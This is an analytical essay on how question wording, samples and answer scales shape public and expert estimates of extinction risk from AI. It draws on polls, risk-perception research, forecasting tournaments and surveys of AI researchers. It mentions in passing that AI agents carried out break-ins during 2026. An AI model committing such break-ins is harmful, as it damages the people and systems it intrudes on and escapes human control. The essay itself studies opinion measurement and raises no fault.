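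Politico's online poll in September asked how great a risk AI poses to humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a lower figure from a poll that asked whether extinction from AI was likely. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the lowest figure, from volunteers who chose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list.

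| Question | Date | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI could threaten human survival | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 63% moderate or greater |
| Whether extinction from AI is likely | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely |
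| Likeliest causes of extinction, up to three | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 US citizens | 16% chose AI |

A voter who puts the risk at 5% could answer the first two questions by saying she is very concerned and the risk is moderate, yet answer the others by denying that extinction is likely and choosing nuclear war as a more likely cause. The September polls came after the summer's break-ins by AI agents and public warnings from AI researchers, which may have made respondents more worried.

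Questions about concern may partly measure how people feel about AI in general. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 38% of adults were very concerned about AI, without mention of any particular danger. In September, 38% were very concerned about human survival. Answers to other questions are less consistent. In one YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. When YouGov asked 20,810 adults in 2023 about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", 46% were concerned. AI is a technology, so the share concerned about "a technology" should be at least as high as the share concerned about AI. Different samples and dates could explain a gap this small, but naming AI may also make the danger easier to imagine.

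### One percent, 15% or 50%?

In June 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the answers to match the population, it estimated a median of 15% and an average of 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. A journalist could accurately report any of these figures, but each would give a different impression of what the public believes.

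The graduates in the survey that accompanied the XPT gave a median of 2% for the same event by the same date. Both surveys recruited through Prolific and asked for percentages, so the format cannot explain this gap. Education might explain it, or nationality, since Britons took part in the XPT survey. Also, before Rethink Priorities asked its respondents to estimate the risk, it showed them a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents may have taken this as a hint that the risk was substantial.

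Survey answers can also differ depending on whether the scale uses words or numbers. Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had used a verbal scale and estimated that 66% of adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In the later survey, half the population gave a probability of 15% or more. If opinions had not changed and the questions were equivalent, at least 16% of adults would have to consider a 15% or greater chance of extinction "not at all likely". The questions did differ, because Rethink Priorities had asked in April about the next 10 and 50 years, but the extra 27 years seem unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy.

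The estimates were far higher at a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

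Sample, wording and answer scale all pushed these figures up:

- The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and about half of the 180 people there are missing from the matched results.
- The question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", set no deadline, and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Rethink Priorities had asked only about extinction, and only by 2100.
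- People chose from seven ranges instead of typing a number. Only one range was below 5%, while five were above 20%. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 4%.

We can isolate the effect of the sample fairly well, because Kestin and Soares also asked about the Center for AI Safety's statement in its original words. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed with it. Rethink Priorities had estimated 59% for US adults, a 2023 YouGov poll found 70% among US voters, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates found about 40%. An audience that agrees so much more often than other groups would probably also give higher probabilities. We can't tell how much of the remaining difference comes from wording and how much from scale, because the Harvard survey changed both.

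Even identical questions can produce very different median answers. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 study by an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes earlier surveys by Spencer Greenberg on the chance of human extinction from any cause within 50 years. Two samples of more than 200 online workers saw the same wording, but one gave a median of 1% and the other 0.00001%, a 100,000-fold difference.

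A median can change greatly between samples even when the answers as a whole barely differ, so these jumps don't prove that the answers are worthless. Suppose 51% of one sample choose a minuscule probability and the rest choose at least 1%. If only 49% of the next sample choose a minuscule probability, the median jumps to at least 1%. This makes the median a particularly unstable summary of this kind of opinion. The share of people above a threshold can be steadier. Across Greenberg's surveys, the share who put the risk at 50% or more ranged only from 11% to 18%. A share like this, perhaps with a threshold of 10%, would also be more useful to a government that wants to know how many voters see a serious danger.

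### Are people making up their answers?

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers are non-attitudes, which people make up on the spot because they have no opinion and the interviewer expects one. Overall results can stay the same while individuals change sides at random, so detecting non-attitudes requires asking the same people again.

Imagine that a share $s$ of people have a settled opinion on a yes-or-no question, and that everyone else flips a coin whenever a pollster asks. If opinion is evenly split, the correlation between people's answers in two surveys is

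$$r = s \times 1 + (1-s) \times 0 = s.$$

In the coin-flipping model, the correlation stays at $s$ however long the pollster waits, whereas real changes of mind would usually lower it over time. Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, their answers correlated about as well over four years as over two, as the model predicts. In 1975, Christopher Achen replied that vague questions can produce low correlations even among people with steady opinions.

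Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a similar test of general opinions about AI. The center interviewed 1,241 US adults from a probability-based panel in February–March 2026 and again in June–July. Between the two interviews, their answers on whether AI would be good or bad for the country over the next ten years correlated at 0.64, and their support for new data centers in their area correlated at 0.55. Their reports of how often they had used AI in the past month correlated at 0.66, so their opinions of AI's impact were about as stable as their reports of their own behaviour.

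People did not answer these questions at random. The correlation of 0.64 may slightly overstate how stable their answers are, because it leaves out about 150 people, presumably those who answered "not sure" at least once. But some of the inconsistency reflects real changes of mind, and people who change their minds for good reasons also lower the correlation. Opposition to local data centers, for example, rose from 49% to 61% in those four months. With only two interviews, we cannot distinguish people who changed their minds for good reasons from people who had no opinion to begin with.

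The Annenberg survey did not ask about extinction, and none of the extinction polls above asked the same people the same question months apart. The Harvard survey came closest, repeating its question after about an hour. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Random answers would have matched less often and moved more evenly up and down. But people can remember what they said an hour ago, and this audience was unusually interested in the subject. Nearly half said they had already heard or read a great deal about the arguments or had expert-level exposure to them.

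Among the 15 people who had heard only a little beforehand, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Such movement among people with weak opinions fits Converse's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they learned something. Kestin and Soares treat people's increased confidence as further evidence that those people updated their beliefs. I find this unconvincing, because a persuasive speaker can make an audience more confident whether or not he is right.

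Ordinary respondents may have thought about extinction much less. In the 2018 study of 395 online workers, 49 volunteered that they rarely or never thought about it. Yet the median confidence in their 50-year estimates was 80 on a 0-to-100 scale. Some may have been confident only that extinction was very unlikely, whatever number they typed.

The reasons people give also suggest that they are not just guessing. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines the explanations of people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and about 9% said that AI would be under our control. People can invent reasons as easily as opinions, but these reasons are at least relevant to the question.

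YouGov's polls also show a trend that guessing would not produce. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% for liberals but was 44% for conservatives. Liberals may have learned more about the risk, or they may have followed politicians and commentators they trust. The poll results are consistent with both explanations, which have very different implications for public competence.

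### Nuclear war first, AI fifth

If people can rank dangers better than they can put numbers on them, their ranking should stay the same when the question format changes. To test whether the format matters, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in summer 2024 to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. It compared their answers with a 2023 YouGov poll in which Britons chose up to three causes from a list. The table adds the American YouGov poll from 2025.

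| Threat | Britain 2023, from a list | Britain 2024, unprompted | United States 2025, from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 42% | 55% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% | 34% |
| Pandemic | 29% | 37% | 26% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 20% | 25% | 22% |
| AI | 17% | 9% | 16% |

Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey of Americans also ranked AI last of these five threats. Pandemics came third every time, and only nuclear war and climate change switched order. When the survey's results for nuclear war were combined with those for other kinds of war, and climate change with other environmental problems, war came first again, by 75% to 65%.

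People are nearly twice as likely to name AI when a survey lists it as an option. Rethink Priorities suggests that when it isn't listed, they may not think of it or may worry that it would sound silly. But this difference is much smaller than the 600,000-fold gap between the two versions of the XPT survey. Rankings can also respond to events. In Britain, the share choosing AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 17% in 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT (YouGov, 2023).

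The comparison somewhat unfairly favours rankings, because AI's share can halve without changing its place among five threats, whereas any change in a probability is visible. A ranking also contains less information, since someone who thinks all five threats are practically impossible can give the same order as someone who expects one of them to kill us by 2050. These polls also asked different people each time, so they show that the public's ranking is steady, but not that individuals' rankings are.

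### From belief to policy

In the 2018 study, people who thought extinction from any cause was more likely were only slightly more inclined to want the government to prioritize preventing it. The correlation was about 0.18, so people's estimates accounted for about 3% of the differences in how much priority they wanted.

The connection is hardly stronger in Jain's poll. In it, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, but most of them, 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two issues. The other 2% or so put AI in their top two. They make up roughly 7% of those who think extinction is likely, compared with 6% of all voters who put AI in their top two. People who thought AI would probably end humanity were therefore about as likely as voters overall to treat it as a leading political issue.

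Britons also seem to want plans for dangers they consider unlikely. In YouGov (2022), 25% named an asteroid among the likeliest causes of extinction and 16% named the bees dying out. Yet 72% wanted the government to prepare for the loss of the bees, and only 57% for an asteroid strike. This can be reasonable, because losing the bees would be terrible even if humanity survived, and a government may be better able to protect bees than to stop an asteroid.

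Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, found that people supported six AI policies, including a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People can want a kill switch, like a pause, for reasons other than a high estimate of extinction risk, such as concern about fraud or cyberattacks. A weak link between people's risk estimates and the policies they support is therefore poor evidence of non-attitudes, but it does mean that correcting voters' risk estimates might change their votes very little.

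Policy preferences also depend on the options a poll offers. In September 2026, 48% of respondents in Politico's poll wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted to slow down. The Data for Progress survey described a specific bill to halt advanced development, and 68% supported it. A campaigner could use these polls to claim that either about a third or about two-thirds of the public wants to stop.

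All three polls nevertheless found more support for restraint than for carrying on as before. So did a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

People also want things that may conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China but also want development to slow down. When respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll had to choose, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. This is better evidence of what people prioritize than support for a pause with no stated downside, though respondents were not told how much of a lead the country would lose.

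The evidence is strong enough to conclude that Americans lean towards restraint and rate AI below several other threats, but not to say what probability they assign to extinction. A yes-or-no ballot question on a restriction would avoid the worst of the instability in voters' probability estimates, but its writer could still change the result by offering a halt without the option to slow down.

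## Are experts better judges of hazards in general?

Experts can estimate probabilities very well when they regularly find out whether they were right, but nobody gets that practice with an event that has never happened, such as an AI catastrophe. People's estimates of that risk change so much with the question that asking experts instead seems the obvious remedy. This assumes that experts see the true risk of a hazard and the public does not, a view that risk researchers accepted for decades on surprisingly thin evidence.

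Much of the evidence comes from the 15 risk professionals in *Rating the Risks*, who thought nuclear power far less risky than the lay groups did. The professionals' ratings correlated at 0.92 with yearly deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. But Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, point out that the laypeople may have scored lower because they took "risk" to mean more than the number of deaths.

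Wright and colleagues also doubt that such generalists were really experts on all 30 hazards. The professionals gave 26 of the hazards higher risk ratings than any lay group did, which is unusual, since experts in most later studies saw less risk than the public. The scale may partly explain their high ratings, because it had no upper limit and people who spread their ratings widely ended up with higher numbers.

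### One check on accuracy in nine studies

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine comparisons of experts and laypeople and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. Most of the original researchers had reported that experts saw less risk than the public, but a lower estimate is not necessarily more accurate. Only one of the nine studies, the one with 15 experts, had checked the estimates against death statistics.

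Even the differences between experts' and laypeople's judgments may have little to do with expertise. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) cites a Dutch study of the millennium bug, a fault that people feared would disable computers in the year 2000. Of the experts, 93% were men and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the laypeople. Men and highly educated people tend to worry less about many hazards, so the two groups might have disagreed even if knowing about computers made no difference.

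Rowe and Wright had almost no data on accuracy to review, so their finding is a reason to run better tests and only weak evidence that experts and laypeople are equally accurate.

### Underwriters against students

Wright, Bolger and Rowe ran a fairer test in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (2002). They compared university students with life insurance underwriters, whose job is to judge how likely applicants are to die. They asked both groups for frequencies instead of "risk", including how likely a person is to die from a condition and how likely someone who already has it is to die from it. Participants also estimated how many times deadlier one condition was than another.

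Both groups put the conditions in roughly the right order, and both overestimated the chance of dying from them. On these direct estimates, the students did no worse than the underwriters. The underwriters were significantly better at judging how many times deadlier one condition was than another, but both groups underestimated these ratios.

The task was familiar to the underwriters. Their chief told the researchers that judging how deadly a condition is for people who have it was the essence of their daily work. But an insurer may not learn for 20 years that it should have refused an applicant. Meanwhile, trainers assess junior underwriters by how closely they agree with senior ones, so a shared error can persist for a whole career.

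### Too sure of their answers

A poor estimate does less harm if the person giving it admits how uncertain it is, but laypeople often don't. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, about 1% of their answers should have been wrong, but 27% were. Even at odds of a million to 1 or more, they were wrong 10% of the time.

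Experts can be just as overconfident as laypeople when they go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues cite a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the engineers' errors had been independent, all seven would miss only once in 128 tests. However, people who learned the same theory may well make the same mistake.

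Experts also overlook what is missing from a list of possible failures. Slovic and colleagues gave students a list of reasons why a car might not start and asked how many of every 100 failures each reason would cause. Some students got a shorter list that left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students who saw the full list assigned 47 failures to these three causes and "all other problems" combined. Those who saw the shorter list should therefore have assigned about 47 to "all other problems", but they assigned only about a third as many. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

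Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found overconfidence even in physics, where researchers take unusual care over measurement error. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), they compared past measurements of constants such as the speed of light with later, more accurate values and found that the published margins of error were consistently too narrow. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, give or take 4. The correct value is about 299,792, so his error was four times the stated margin.

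### Toxicologists and their employers

Experts' judgments may also favor their employers' interests. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Those who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident that animal tests predict effects on human health. But when an animal test found that a chemical caused cancer, they tended to be less confident than the other toxicologists that it would cause cancer in people.

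Bias could explain this reversal, but so could other things. Cancer tests often give animals far larger doses than people ever encounter, and toxicologists in industry may know more about that problem. People who already think chemicals are safe may be more willing to work for a chemical company, so the employer need not have changed anyone's mind. The survey can't show which group was right, but it does show that whether toxicologists consider a chemical safe may depend on which toxicologists someone asks.

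Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada with 150 toxicologists and 1,506 members of the public (*Intuitive Toxicology II*). Each group's trust in animal tests again depended on what the tests found.

| Agreed that animal tests predict effects on people | Toxicologists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| For reactions to chemicals in general | 66% | 60% |
| When the test finds that a chemical causes cancer | 51% | 82% |

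Only 43% of the Canadian toxicologists agreed that experts can accurately estimate the health risks of chemicals in the environment. Their British colleagues were more confident, according to *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, but they disagreed considerably about how toxic particular chemicals were after reading the same summaries of animal studies. As in the United States, toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those in universities.

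### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The Space Shuttle offers a rare chance to check experts' estimates of a small probability against what happened later. After the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, reported that NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the lowest. Feynman noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

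NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and ended the programme in 2011 after 135 flights. Feynman collected the estimates after the *Challenger* accident, so testing them on that accident would be unfair. The table therefore also gives the chance of at least one loss in the 110 flights that followed it.

| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of a loss in the last 110 flights |
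|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.00135 | 0.11% |

The record of two losses, or about one in 68 flights, is far closer to the engineers' figure. The engineers may also have been too optimistic. Near the end of the programme, NASA's safety analysts estimated that the earliest flights had carried a risk of roughly one in ten.

Many of the managers were engineers by training, so the thousandfold gap was not simply due to a lack of technical education. Feynman suspected that managers either wanted to reassure the government that paid for the shuttle or had lost touch with their engineers. He also compared their estimate with the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. About one in 25 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, and he thought that even great care would probably not reduce this to one in 1,000. A member of Congress without technical training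 could have used the same record to doubt the managers, though the public might not have produced a good estimate unaided.

The physicist John Holdren, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, had made a more general argument about nuclear power in 1976. He thought that safety analyses of such complex systems were so likely to contain serious errors that the tiny probabilities they produced were meaningless. Suppose an analysis gives an accident probability of $p$, but has a chance $e$ of being seriously wrong, in which case the true probability is $q$. The overall probability is

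$$P = (1-e)\,p + e\,q.$$

If an analysis puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that it is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, then the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same argument applies to anyone who is confident that the risk from AI is one in a billion. It doesn't show that the risk is high, because the result depends on the chance of error and the risk if the analysis is wrong, and someone has to judge both.

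### When is expertise real?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgment, while another psychologist, Gary Klein, had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were impressively good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the professional has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

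Wright and colleagues call a similar idea "learnability" and add that the question should resemble the expert's normal work. Their best example is weather forecasters, who have plenty of data, make forecasts every day, and soon learn whether they were right. For some types of weather, US forecasters have been more accurate than statistical methods. But experience alone is not enough. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet they were no better than laypeople at judging how often certain hands occur, apparently because they had no reason to keep track.

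Experts can learn from rare events if somebody investigates each one. Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced Turkish military helicopter pilots, who averaged about 2,400 flying hours, with 28 trainees, who averaged 55. All were men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school, which removes many of the differences that concerned Rowe and Wright. Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident. On average, the pilots' ratings correlated at 0.29 with how often the incidents had occurred, and the trainees' ratings at −0.04. The pilots also rated lightning strikes, bird strikes and electrical failures as less risky than the trainees did, and none of these appeared in the incident record.

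A correlation of 0.29 is still low. Thomson and colleagues again asked about "risk", and the pilots gave higher ratings to incidents they thought more likely to injure or kill someone. But the comparison suggests that experts can improve without daily feedback. After each accident, a committee sent every unit a report on the causes, and pilots discussed it. Thomson and colleagues add that the chance of something like a hydraulic failure stays much the same for years, so old reports remain useful.

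An AI catastrophe meets almost none of these conditions. Investigators have no past catastrophes to study, and AI changes so quickly that lessons from one system may not apply to the next. Smaller failures, such as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, are useful evidence about catastrophe only if similar causes could produce both.

Even when experts get feedback, it can mislead them. Wright and colleagues describe a waiter who gives poor service to customers he expects to tip badly, then takes their bad tips as proof that he was right. An AI developer faces the opposite problem. If she thinks a system is dangerous, adds safeguards and sees no disaster, she can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the system was never dangerous.

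Wright and colleagues expect experts' probability estimates to be about as poor as the public's when experts cannot learn from outcomes. They mention "mad cow disease" in Britain in the early 1990s, when experts had to predict how many people would catch a fatal illness from infected beef. The experts' predictions of later deaths were poor, and politicians quoted them selectively to calm the public. But one bad forecast of a new disease can't establish a general rule, and nobody can test the rule on events that have never happened.

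### Knowing how things go wrong

Experts who cannot estimate a risk accurately may still know far more than the public about what causes it. Tests on frequencies of death do not measure this knowledge. A student could estimate deaths from a disease as well as an underwriter does and still not know how much of a chemical is safe to drink. The most basic principle of toxicology is that how harmful a substance is depends on the dose. Neil and colleagues found that fewer than half of their Portland respondents, and fewer than a quarter in a national sample, recognized that exposure to a carcinogen does not make cancer likely. In Canada, 83% of toxicologists rejected the claim that someone exposed to a carcinogen will probably get cancer.

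This kind of knowledge can guide a decision even without a reliable probability. The night before *Challenger*'s last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made its booster rockets, argued for a delay because the rubber seals might fail in the cold. They could not say exactly how likely a disaster was, but they understood how one could happen and that waiting for warmer weather would reduce the risk. Managers overruled them, and a seal failed.

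Causal knowledge has limits too. Doctors once used radiation to treat enlarged tonsils, and the mechanics overlooked the missing causes even though they understood cars well. Toxicologists can test different doses, but nobody can experiment on an AI system that does not exist yet. Experts are therefore more reliable when they compare options, such as two ways of keeping a system under control, than when they estimate the total risk. An expert's explanation of how a catastrophe could happen and what would make it less likely should count for more with voters than the expert's estimate of its probability.

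## Do AI experts judge AI risk better than the public?

AI experts get feedback on their predictions of AI progress, because developers release new systems every few months, but they get none on their predictions of catastrophe. Researchers have therefore been able to test experts' predictions of progress, which seem to be more accurate than the public's. For catastrophe, researchers can only check whether experts' estimates have the same faults as everyone else's, and some do.

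### The tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts on various threats to humanity. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, swaps these two numbers, but she also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, which couldn't be true if there were only 80.) Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams, and could win prizes for good written arguments. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the winners, so for dates after 2030 the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

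The table shows the median estimates for AI, using the tournament's 10% threshold for catastrophe and counting fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
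| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 implies 240 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' implies 30 million. The experts' median is based on forecasts from only 29 people.

The two groups agreed much more about how to divide resources. When the institute asked them to split an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI one, so Hadshar suggests they may have seen AI as the more neglected problem.

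Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. If people who predict opinions well also predict events well, this is evidence for the lower estimates. But the top fifth of AI experts was five people. The superforecasters' advantage in predicting answers also came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Superforecasters predicted the experts' answers no better than the experts did.

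### Thirty-eight questions with answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which put them at about the 3rd percentile. This is the most direct evidence that specialists forecast better than the public on subjects like these.

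However, individual participants did not forecast more accurately than two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or assume that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A voter who looked up the trend and extended it would have done about as well as a typical expert. Neither rule is much help with catastrophe, because there is no trend in AI catastrophes to extend, and a forecast of no change would be right every year until a catastrophe happened.

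Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but their accuracy differed on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
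| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and superforecasters expected the least. On each outcome, the experts' forecasts fit the result about 2 to 4 times as well as the superforecasters' (the ratio between the two columns). Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that assumes the outcomes were independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the fair figure may be nearer to the individual ratios.

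The experts may have done better on AI because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field and optimism happened to be right about AI, rather than because they had special insight. Experts on climate technology also expected fast progress, and they were wrong. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the true figure was $7.50.

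If experts do understand AI's progress better, that matters to the dispute about extinction, because superforecasters doubted that very advanced AI would arrive soon. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times before. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous advanced AI would be, not when it will arrive, and tests of mathematics and reading provide very little evidence about that danger.

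The institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. This makes it hard to argue that either the worried participants or the calm ones deserve more trust because they are better forecasters. Forecasting skill may still help people judge catastrophic risk, since 38 questions measure skill only roughly and the analysis could have missed a modest link between skill and risk estimates.

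More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### What the public expects from AI

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a larger group every month or so in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists, so many study AI's effects rather than build it. It also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the population.

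In the first three surveys, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the comparisons and more in 21%.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| US working hours that involve generative AI in 2030 (median) | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars at the end of 2030 (median) | 20% | 12% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from drugs AI discovered, 2040 (median) | 25% | 15% |
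| Chance that AI matters at least as much as electricity or cars by 2040 (average) | 63% | 43% |
| Share of the group expecting AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 23% | 6% |

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts this time. Where they differed, they tended to expect less progress.

Most of these forecasts concern 2030 or later, but the one about FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, can already be compared with events. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026 after an OpenAI model scored 97.6%. The panel's exact criterion may differ from Epoch's, but more than three-quarters of the experts and 94% of the public had not expected mastery even by 2030. As in the XPT, both groups expected too little progress, and AI experts came closer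 than the group they were compared with, though one benchmark can't settle which group forecasts better.

This counts against the view that the public exaggerates AI. If AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, people who underestimate its progress will tend to worry too little or too late.

Later LEAP surveys have covered harms. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, experts see roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. When Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, some forecasters took the decision as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in soon, while others argued that voluntary restraint would replace government action.

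### The same question in different words

The public's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how a pollster asks for them. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has tested AI researchers for a similar weakness by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, defined as people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Each person who answered about extinction saw one of three versions of the question.

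| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity. Terrorists might also use AI to make a virus, for example. Loss of control therefore can't be more likely to end humanity than AI advances in general, yet the researchers' median probability for it was twice as high. The gap between the averages is also larger than chance would usually produce, and the smaller 2022 survey found the same medians. Perhaps the specific story seemed likelier because it is easier to picture, as may have happened when YouGov asked about AI rather than "a technology". But some researchers may have misread the question as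 asking what would happen if humans did lose control, in which case a higher answer would make sense.

Predictions about timing varied even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the 69-year gap. They note that people asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs first, such as surgeon, which may have made full automation seem further away.

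The question format also affected the forecasts. Some researchers saw a list of probabilities and gave a year for each, while others saw a list of years and gave a probability for each. On the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second.

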